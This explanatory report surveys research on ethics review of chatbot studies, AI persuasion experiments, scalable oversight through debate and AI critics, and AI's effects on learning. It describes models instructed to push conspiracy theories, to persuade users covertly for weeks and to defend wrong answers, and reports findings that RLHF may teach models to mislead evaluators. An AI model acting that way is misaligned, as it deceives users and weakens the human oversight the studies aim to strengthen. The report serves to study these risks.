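The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues that many university boards delay research without protecting participants any better. In a flu vaccine trial that IFP cites, hospitals and clinics that relied on one central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days for the others. The worst delay IFP found was 2.5 years, for a study that used only samples already in storage. The university required a staff member to write the application, and the first draft alone took six months. An independent board told IFP that the study would almost certainly have been exempt. Its decision would have cost $1,105 and taken about a week.

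Boards are also inconsistent. A review of 52 studies found that boards varied widely in their speed and judgments, even on identical proposals. This makes it harder to run the same experiment at several universities, since one board may see planted chatbot errors as routine and another may see them as serious deception.

IFP's figures come from medicine. Most chatbot experiments carry less risk and should qualify for exempt or expedited review, so 121 days is probably too pessimistic for them. Boards can also make a study worse or discourage researchers from starting it. The US health department acknowledged in 2011 that some boards overestimate risks. A board that insists on advance warning of every deception can spoil an experiment that relies on planted errors. US researchers also usually need a parent's permission to study children. This protection is sensible, but a study of teenagers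 who confide in chatbots would miss those who hide it from their parents. A researcher with a deadline may study adults instead.

IFP wants federally funded researchers to be able to choose any qualified board, including independent ones that charge a fee. Universities would no longer be able to block a study on ethical grounds. Independent boards already handled 48% of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. Boards that depend on fees might be lenient, but IFP responds that they all follow the same federal rules, that a failed audit could put them out of business, and that there is no evidence that university boards are ethically superior. However, IFP's comparison measures time and fees, so it doesn't show that independent boards protect participants equally well.

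Defenders of university review can reply that delay allows more scrutiny, which is sometimes true. If the Zurich researchers had gone back to their committee before personalising the arguments, they might have lost a few weeks, but the committee could have objected to the profiling. But participants gain nothing from six months spent waiting for a staff writer. The useful part of the delay is the time a qualified person spends thinking about the risks, and total approval times don't show how long that is.

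### Why people object to experiments

Universities may also face more criticism for testing a change than companies do for making it. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director could introduce either of two safety measures for all patients, or randomly assign patients to the two to see which worked better. People often found the experiment inappropriate even though they accepted either measure for everyone. The researchers called this the A/B effect. Some participants seemed to think that an experiment needs consent but a general policy doesn't, or that experts should already know what works, but neither belief fully explained the effect.

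Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) disagree. Their paper *Critical Condition* reports six studies in which people judged company experiments or the policies those experiments tested. People did not find an experiment less acceptable than the worst policy it tested. On this view, people object to what a company does to its customers, whether or not it is running a test.

If Meyer and her colleagues are right, a company that makes its chatbot more flattering for everyone may get fewer complaints than a university that tests the flattering version on half of 300 volunteers. Yet only the university would find out whether the flattery did harm. A board that mainly fears complaints could therefore block a useful experiment while companies make the same change without testing it. The A/B effect explains little of the anger about Zurich, because the forum had banned undisclosed AI accounts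 whether or not anyone was studying them. The effect may explain more of the anger about Facebook, whose software was already choosing which posts people saw.

### What review gives universities

Ethics approval helps researchers reach people they couldn't otherwise study. Most prominent medical journals require it, and federally funded hospitals must have studies reviewed even when the studies get no federal money. A university team that wants to test a chatbot with psychiatric patients already has a board that knows the procedure. A company can pay a commercial board, but it still has to persuade the hospital that it is interested in more than its product.

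Approval doesn't guarantee that a study is ethical, as the Zurich draft shows, and academics don't always seek it. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned ethics review. Many of these studies only analyse public posts, which is much less intrusive than arguing with people under a false identity.

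The moderators of r/changemyview had helped academic researchers before and said they were still happy to do so, especially when researchers approached them first. But other communities may be less forgiving. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at Georgia Tech, and other academics worried that the uproar could hamper more conventional research on how AI influences people. Researchers doing that work may now find it harder to recruit participants, even if their own review boards are much stricter than Zurich's.

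## What have experiments on AI persuasion found, and who ran them?

In experiments, a text conversation with a chatbot lasting about ten minutes typically moves people's stated opinions by 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, which is more than expert human persuaders achieve. Most of the change fades within months, and eight weeks of covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use had almost no effect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and university researchers jointly ran the largest of these experiments, and AI companies have published smaller ones.

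### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers recruit volunteers, usually from an online panel. Each participant reads a political statement, rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100, discusses it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rates it again.

Suppose the average rating rises from 45 to 57. Some of that rise may have nothing to do with the chatbot, because people often give a different answer when they think about a question twice. Researchers therefore randomly assign other participants to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation. If the control group ends at 47, the chatbot's effect is 10 percentage points. Small shifts by nearly everyone or large shifts by a few could produce that average, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

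Control groups differ between studies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so both groups talked to an AI.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is harder to apply when a chatbot gives false reasons, as chatbots often did in these experiments.

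### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by researchers at AISI, Oxford, the London School of Economics (LSE), Stanford and MIT. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers compared four ways of making a model more persuasive:

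- Extra training helped smaller models a lot. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies each time and send the one with the best score. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained less than a point.
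- Prompting also mattered. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was only told to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on storytelling or on people's moral values did less well than the factual one.
- Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points.
- Personalising the arguments added less than half a point on average, even when the model knew the person's age, politics and reasons for their view. The Zurich researchers also found little benefit from profiling people.

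The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted much of the difference in persuasion between conditions, but the most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

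The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

The study also found that the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, while the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Outside researchers could measure these differences but couldn't see what OpenAI had changed in training.

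### Chatbots against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments by researchers from AISI, Oxford, Stanford and LSE, in which AI and human persuaders tried to win over 6,923 people. To give the AI strong opponents, the researchers drew one group from a tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed to change people's minds, and recruited another of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them, but the AI beat them by 4.6 points. It also beat professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

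The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters. These debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, it tied with the coached debaters instead of beating them. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

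This suggests that the AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it could deliver. That advantage may be smaller in speech, where nobody can take in 294 words at once. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text, as a real campaign could. And they were typing to strangers, whereas a doctor messaging a patient might do better.

The number of claims an AI makes seems to matter more than length alone. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested how AI talks people out of conspiracy theories. Halving the length of the AI's replies did not detectably weaken the effect, but the shorter conversations still contained about 18 claims each. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by less than 4 points, compared with nearly 14 in the short conversations.

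Participants were bad at spotting false claims. In the contest with the debaters and canvassers, people were about as likely to feel that their partner had lied to them when few of the partner's claims were false as when many were. This makes Simon's point that people can inspect and reject reasons less reassuring.

In the last of the four experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with the control group, while talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. But £1 of unexpected money is easy to give away, so the result is weak evidence about larger or regular donations.

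### Political action and conspiracy beliefs

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions in 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to get participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate page and submitted them. The conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

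The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was effective at changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies raised the rate by 23.7 points. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the petition, but it mostly got signatures from people who did.

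The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on action, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated because they compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other. The eight versions in the second experiment all raised signing by fairly similar amounts, so a real relationship would have been hard to detect. The different results for supporters and opponents are a better reason not to use opinion change as a measure of action. A campaign that wants people to vote may care more about supporters who stay at home than about opponents who might change their minds.

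In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI is better at spreading true beliefs than false ones. This is the latest version of the conspiracy study whose debriefing was described earlier. The researchers came from universities including Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell, and from the nonprofit FAR.AI. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model then argued for or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

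With the usual safeguards, GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. A version without safeguards produced similar results. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people and ended 99% confident. That fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which the AI corrected its false claims. On average, people believed the theory less after the correction than they had at the start.

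Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points, while the AI remained about as good at debunking. GPT-5.2, a newer model, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. These results are useful to AI companies, which control both the instructions and the training. Such measures offer less protection against someone who runs an open model without safeguards.

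### Why one session and eight weeks give different answers

Opinions drift back after a conversation. In the *Levers* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The researchers who had tested AI against debaters and canvassers contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. About two-thirds of the participants in the opinion experiments answered the follow-up, which the researchers hadn't preregistered. Still, participants who had only said what the researchers seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep doing so months later.

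A single session also guarantees that the paid participant hears the argument. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Voters may not receive the message, because they can close the chat window or never open it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people that tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. One group used a specially built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's view without disclosing that it was doing so. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

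Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved them by 21. These figures are for a question with two possible answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the other studies' points on a 0 to 100 scale. In standard deviations, which measure an effect against the normal spread of opinions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, so the open conversation was about ten times as effective.

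The most likely reason is that the covert chatbot had far fewer chances to argue. If someone uses a chatbot mainly for recipes and emails, an economic policy may rarely come up. The result reflects both how often people saw the arguments and how well the arguments worked. Secrecy doesn't seem to have given the chatbot much of an advantage. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect.

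Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good argument about the average user and a single policy, but it is less reassuring about people who seek out political conversations or a company that steers its chatbot on many topics at once. Even a one-point effect could matter in a close election if it held across millions of users, although an effect that small is hard to measure precisely.

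It is also unclear how much chatbots influence people without being told to persuade them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that ordinary informational chats did not meaningfully change political views, but chats with models instructed to argue for a side did. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that voice conversations shifted opinions even without such instructions. The difference may come from the topic, the model or the use of speech, so it is too early to assume that ordinary chats are harmless.

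Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the effects seen in studies have not carried over to the real world. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, the results should be visible by now. This is some evidence against very large effects, but a shift of one or two points could easily go unnoticed because campaigns rarely randomize whom they contact and covert operators try not to leave traces.

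### What the companies have published

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Fewer than 4,000 participants read short arguments, written either by people or by Claude models, and rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, was about as persuasive as the human writers. Anthropic included a control condition and released the data. But testing a single written argument may reveal little about how persuasive a chatbot is. In the *Levers* study, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

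OpenAI reported persuasion experiments in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a document that describes how the company tested the model. In the voice experiments, with more than 3,800 survey participants in the US, conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human. A week later the AI's effect had almost disappeared. OpenAI had set its risk thresholds in advance, but it did not publish the participants' data.

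Some later OpenAI system cards used tests that are quick to repeat for each new model but don't show whether anyone changed their mind. In one, raters compared human and model replies to archived r/changemyview posts. In another, one model tried to persuade another to give it money. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its main safety framework and said it would address persuasion risks through usage rules and other policies. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, are much closer to the academic work in size and method.

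| Study | Who ran it | People | What they measured | Comparison | Preregistered? | Open data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Levers* | AISI and four universities | 76,977 | Agreement, 0–100 | No persuasive conversation | Yes | Code and replication materials |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | AISI and three universities | 6,923 | Agreement and donations | Neutral AI chat; human persuaders | Yes, except the follow-up | Data and code, but only 24 transcripts |
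| Petition experiments | AISI and three universities | 14,779 | Signatures, donations and agreement | Neutral AI chat | Yes, with some exploratory analyses | Data and code |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic | Under 4,000 | Agreement, 1–7 | Control condition; human-written arguments | Not reported | Yes |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o voice tests, 2024 | OpenAI | Over 3,800 | Change of opinion | Human speakers | Risk thresholds only | No |

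Independent researchers can also compare rival companies' products. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. A company could run the same comparison, but readers would have more reason to doubt a ranking that made its own model look good.

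Companies do have better evidence of actual misuse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* states that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI in two-way conversations, and bases this partly on a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse. A university survey is unlikely to find such operations, because the people behind them don't volunteer for research.

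### What came from universities and what from government

The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) calls the *Levers* study a joint project of the Oxford Internet Institute and AISI. Credit is hard to divide between them because some researchers work for both, including Kobi Hackenburg, who conceived the later contest between AI and expert humans.

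AISI funded that contest and did much of the engineering. Ed Saunders of AISI led work on the platform that matched participants with AI or human persuaders in real time, and two other AISI staff helped with the engineering. Luke Hewitt of Stanford and Ben Tappin of LSE advised on the statistics. Many of the persuasion strategies in the *Levers* study also came from academic research on politics and psychology.

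Academics have tested thousands of people without AISI, so a large sample doesn't require government money. The money made more difference to the unusual parts of the work, such as hiring champion debaters and professional canvassers and having them online at the same time as the people they were trying to persuade.

University partners don't always add an ethics review. The paper on the petition experiments has authors from Oxford, Stanford and LSE, but it reports approval only from AISI's own board. Government involvement can also limit openness. AISI doesn't let researchers share conversation transcripts with third parties, because they often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Other researchers can rerun the statistics for the contest with expert humans, but they can read only 24 of its nearly 19,000 conversations.

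## Can people check an AI's work, and who has tested this?

With the right help, people can check some AI work that they couldn't have done themselves. In the best-known experiments, judges who had never read a story answered hard questions about it correctly 84% to 88% of the time after two debaters had argued over the answer. A later experiment on real-world facts got much weaker results. People also often keep following a single AI adviser that is always wrong. University researchers ran most of these studies, several with AI company staff.

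### How to test people on questions they can't answer

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It is hard to test because an experimenter who doesn't know the right answer can't tell whether a participant has found it. Experimenters therefore need questions that they can answer but their participants can't.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) created this gap by letting the debaters read a science-fiction story that was hidden from the judge. The questions about the stories came from a reading test, where careful readers had already agreed on the answers.

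Suppose the question is why a ship's captain turned back. The judge sees two answers, that the fuel was low or that the captain was afraid, and starts at 50% for each. Each debater defends one answer. They write their opening statements at the same time, each up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marks as genuine. The first debater quotes a line about the fuel gauge. The second quotes a later line in which the captain admits the gauge was broken. The judge moves to 70% for fear, asks the first debater to explain the admission, gets a weak reply and stops at 90%.

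The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they asked for. This judge scores −0.20 if fear is correct and −3.37 if it is wrong. A judge who stayed at 50% and asked for no extra rounds would score −1, so judges do best by reporting their doubts honestly.

Researchers test whether the second debater helps by comparing debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is a harsh version of asking a chatbot that might be misleading you.

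### The first debate experiments

Researchers at New York University ran 413 sessions with 19 people, including 12 students from the university's debating team. Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and in 74% of sessions with a single human expert. Experts who argued alone for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 played the experts, debate made no detectable difference (judges were right 78% of the time, against 80% with one expert). GPT-4 kept repeating its quotations and was bad at defending false answers.

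The judges caused some of the mistakes themselves. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. The comparison is also weaker because six participants belonged to the research team and the researchers added the single-expert sessions partway through the project.

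AI debaters did better a few months later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used the same reading test. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single AI expert and 60% with no help. In separate tests with AI judges, as supporters of debate had hoped, making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, whereas making a single expert more persuasive lowered it.

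Irving and Askell described an informal debate in which the judge's questions seemed to help. Khan and colleagues tested this and found that judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. But their debaters, like those in New York, could prove that a quotation was real. Otherwise, a debater could have invented a different story, and the judge would have had no way to find out.

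### Reviewing code with an AI critic

OpenAI tested a different kind of help on a more realistic task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew which bugs reviewers should find. Other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the code. They spent about 50 minutes on each review.

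CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its reviews to human ones in 63% of cases. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. They helped mainly by removing bad comments, and less often by adding new ones.

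The contractors' poor results don't show what the best programmers could do. OpenAI's researchers thought some people could surely beat the model, and they attributed the gap mainly to the contractors' short reviews and secondarily to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries. However, the contractors came from the same pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, so their judgment was what mattered.

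### Can training on human approval make errors harder to spot?

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the chatbot may learn to produce them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human feedback makes its errors harder for people to catch. They recruited 35 freelancers to check answers about stories and 10 students to check computer programs. The evaluators could see the story or run the program, but had only three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, yet the evaluators approved their work more often. The share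 of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task, and the share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

The result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories very short during training. They estimate that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer to about 87% of the questions. The second model, which scored the answers, was never given the story. A chatbot trained this way can only learn to sound right. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real human evaluators don't see everything either.

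Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training set-ups with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two set-ups, and they accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. The evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers, so it still shows that people under time pressure miss errors in convincing work, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such work.

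### Have the early results held up?

Much of the later research on debate has used AI models as judges. For example, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) left the comparison with human judges to future work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of oversight methods on four games. Debate did better than other methods in those tests, but every method worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

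Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 participants through Prolific and wrote questions about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed, whereas the New York judges had started with no opinion. Each participant read one short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

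Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single AI expert, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, well within the margin of error. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The percentages imply a group of about 90 people, too few to be confident that 57.6% is better than guessing. In a larger sample, which also includes people who later discussed the debate in groups, accuracy after reading was a more encouraging 61.3%. Combining several judges' votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting judges talk to each other added nothing.

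Debate still seems to help, but far less than in the reading experiments. The newer study had no verified quotations, and its judges had stronger prior beliefs and no special training. Any of these differences could explain the drop. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. At the same threshold, though on a different confidence scale, Carro and colleagues' participants were right 74% of the time.

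AI judges behaved differently from people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Three small open models also got worse, and one of those drops was statistically significant. Researchers therefore can't assume that a cheap AI judge will respond as human judges would.

### Following advice that is wrong

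In a debate, judges know that one side must be wrong, but someone using a single AI assistant doesn't know whether its answer is wrong. They can overrely on the assistant, which includes accepting its wrong answers, or underrely on it, which means rejecting its right ones. Someone who always agrees with the assistant avoids underreliance but accepts all of its errors.

Researchers need to give people a mix of right and wrong advice, then count separately how often they accept the wrong advice and reject the right advice. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) does this with people who report illegal online content. Each of 300 participants got correct AI help on one report and faulty help on another. The faulty help was chosen at random to be a near miss, an overly broad suggestion or an irrelevant one. Ideally researchers also record people's answers before giving the advice,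 because someone who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have believed it already.

Other studies test whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), two groups, one with an AI assistant and one without, reviewed the kind of court case a plaintiff can win because the defendant never responds. Researchers can compare both groups with the AI's own recommendations.

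*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 such experiments. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI 85% and the two together 80%. The doctor does better with the AI's help, but the AI alone would do better still. Combinations did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

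*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an updated analysis in which AI agents find and code the studies, estimates the average loss at 0.35 standard deviations. The margins of error overlap, so the result doesn't show that the problem is growing.

These findings are a concern for human oversight, which matters most when the AI is more capable than the person. But a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI on average may still be well worth having if they block one disastrous action, even if they also wrongly reject a few good answers.

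Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice when an adviser is bad. Participants answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI and answered again. The researchers told the AI to argue for the right answer in the first four conversations with some participants, and for a wrong answer in the first four with others. In the fifth conversation, the AI always disagreed with the participant.

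In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those with a reliable adviser adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose adviser had been wrong every time. In the second experiment, 128 students never saw the correct answers. The figures were 90% and 89%, even though these students rated the bad adviser as wrong somewhat more often than the reliable one.

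The students had felt unsure about those fifth questions. A third experiment, with 420 students, instead used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so following the adviser always meant giving up a right answer. With feedback, 67% followed a previously reliable adviser and 21% followed an unreliable one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

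The students mostly trusted the AI from the start and lost trust only when they saw it fail. This is a problem for oversight, because people who supervise a system that knows more than they do often learn the right answer late or never. The setup was artificial, because the researchers had told the AI to defend false answers, and a normal chatbot is wrong less often. But users may have even less reason to check a chatbot that is usually right.

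In the fourth experiment, participants recruited through Prolific had either GPT-5 or another person as an adviser, and all of them got feedback. They ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's 65% of the time. In the last conversation, 22% of participants rejected the right answer when GPT-5 argued for it, and 63% accepted the wrong answer when GPT-5 argued for that.

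### What labs and universities each brought

| Study | Who ran it | Who judged | What made checking hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | New York University, with some authors also at Cohere or Anthropic | 19 university employees, mostly student debaters | Hidden story |
| Khan and colleagues | University College London, Anthropic and others | 21 trained annotators | Hidden story |
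| McAleese and colleagues | OpenAI | Paid programmers | Subtle bugs |
| Wen and colleagues | Four universities and Anthropic | 35 freelancers and 10 students | Short time limits |
| Carro and colleagues | Mostly universities and institutes in Argentina and Europe | 507 people, nearly all from an online panel | Unfamiliar facts and false beliefs |
| Jones and colleagues | Stony Brook University and the University of California San Diego | Students, then an online panel | Counterintuitive questions |

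OpenAI's study would have been the hardest for a university to copy. It used real ChatGPT training data, experienced contractors and a critic that OpenAI had trained, and data collection took several months. Academics can usually work only with the models that companies sell. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and colleagues ran their fourth experiment, so they had to switch to GPT-5, which was better at sticking to the position it was told to defend. Chandna and colleagues said they left out some tests because their academic computing budget was tight. Each of their training runs took eight specialised chips about three days.

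The psychologists were better at measuring trust. Jones and colleagues drew on decades of experiments about human advisers, pretested their questions on 90 other students, and calculated how often people would have switched answers by chance. They also preregistered their predictions, including one that proved wrong, that people would learn to distrust a bad adviser without feedback. By contrast, Wen and colleagues paid evaluators in a way that discouraged them from saying they were unsure, and warned readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

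But these studies aren't a clean comparison of universities and companies. Samuel Bowman, who has worked at both New York University and Anthropic, co-wrote three of the six. Wen and colleagues' study had training problems despite its connection to Anthropic, and outside academics found them by reading the published code.

### Can students and online workers stand in for professionals?

Students and online workers are good enough to test whether an effect exists, but probably not to estimate how often a trained overseer would fail. As Irving and Askell pointed out, an organisation can choose its judges. In the New York experiment, the better half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of debates between people. Khan and colleagues started with 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their answers well. Jones and colleagues' most worrying result is that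 people don't learn to distrust a bad adviser without feedback. They tested this only on psychology undergraduates, because everyone in the online experiment got feedback.

Experts can still be misled by an AI's mistakes, though. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Professionals at work may also be less alert than participants in an experiment. The debate judges knew that one of the two answers was false, but a reviewer at work might see hundreds of good answers before a bad one and may have stopped checking for errors by then.

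Many laboratory studies ask ordinary participants to predict who will reoffend, with or without a computer's risk score, but *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, identifies only one field trial that randomized whether real judges received AI risk assessments. In Kentucky, according to a 2018 study that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes, judges adjusted their decisions to a new risk tool and then drifted back towards their old practice, which an experiment lasting one afternoon would have missed.

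## Does AI assistance weaken learning and skill over months?

AI assistance can weaken learning when students let it do the work for them, but several trials have found no harm, and some have found gains. Nobody knows yet whether it weakens skills over many months, because the trials have been too short. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) collected 14 randomized trials that compared students with and without AI, and the longest lasted eight weeks. The best-known evidence of professionals losing a skill comes from a before-and-after comparison in Polish hospitals, not a randomized trial.

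### Separating help from learning

Suppose one class practises algebra with a chatbot and gets 80% of the problems right, while another class practises alone and gets 60%. The first class may have learned more, or the chatbot may have supplied the answers. To find out, researchers have to take the chatbot away and test both classes. If the first class now scores 50% and the second 60%, the chatbot helped students solve the practice problems, but they learned less than the students who practised alone.

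People forget, so a good trial tests them again weeks later. It also needs nearly everyone to come back. If the students who relied most on AI skip the final test, the AI group will look better than it is.

Failing to learn a skill is different from losing one. To show that a doctor has lost skill, researchers need to know how well that doctor performed before using AI. Most studies of students instead measure how well they learn something new.

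### The trial in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes a trial of AI help with mathematics, involving nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. One group practised with GPT-4 in a form much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld solutions, and a third had no AI. PsyPost reports that about fifty classes took part, with four 90-minute sessions.

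During practice, grades were 48% higher with plain GPT-4 than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor version. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with plain GPT-4 scored 17% lower than the no-AI group, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as that group. Contractor and Reyes put the two differences at 0.19 and 0.01 standard deviations. By their figures, the 17% gap was only about five marks out of 100, because marks were low to begin with.

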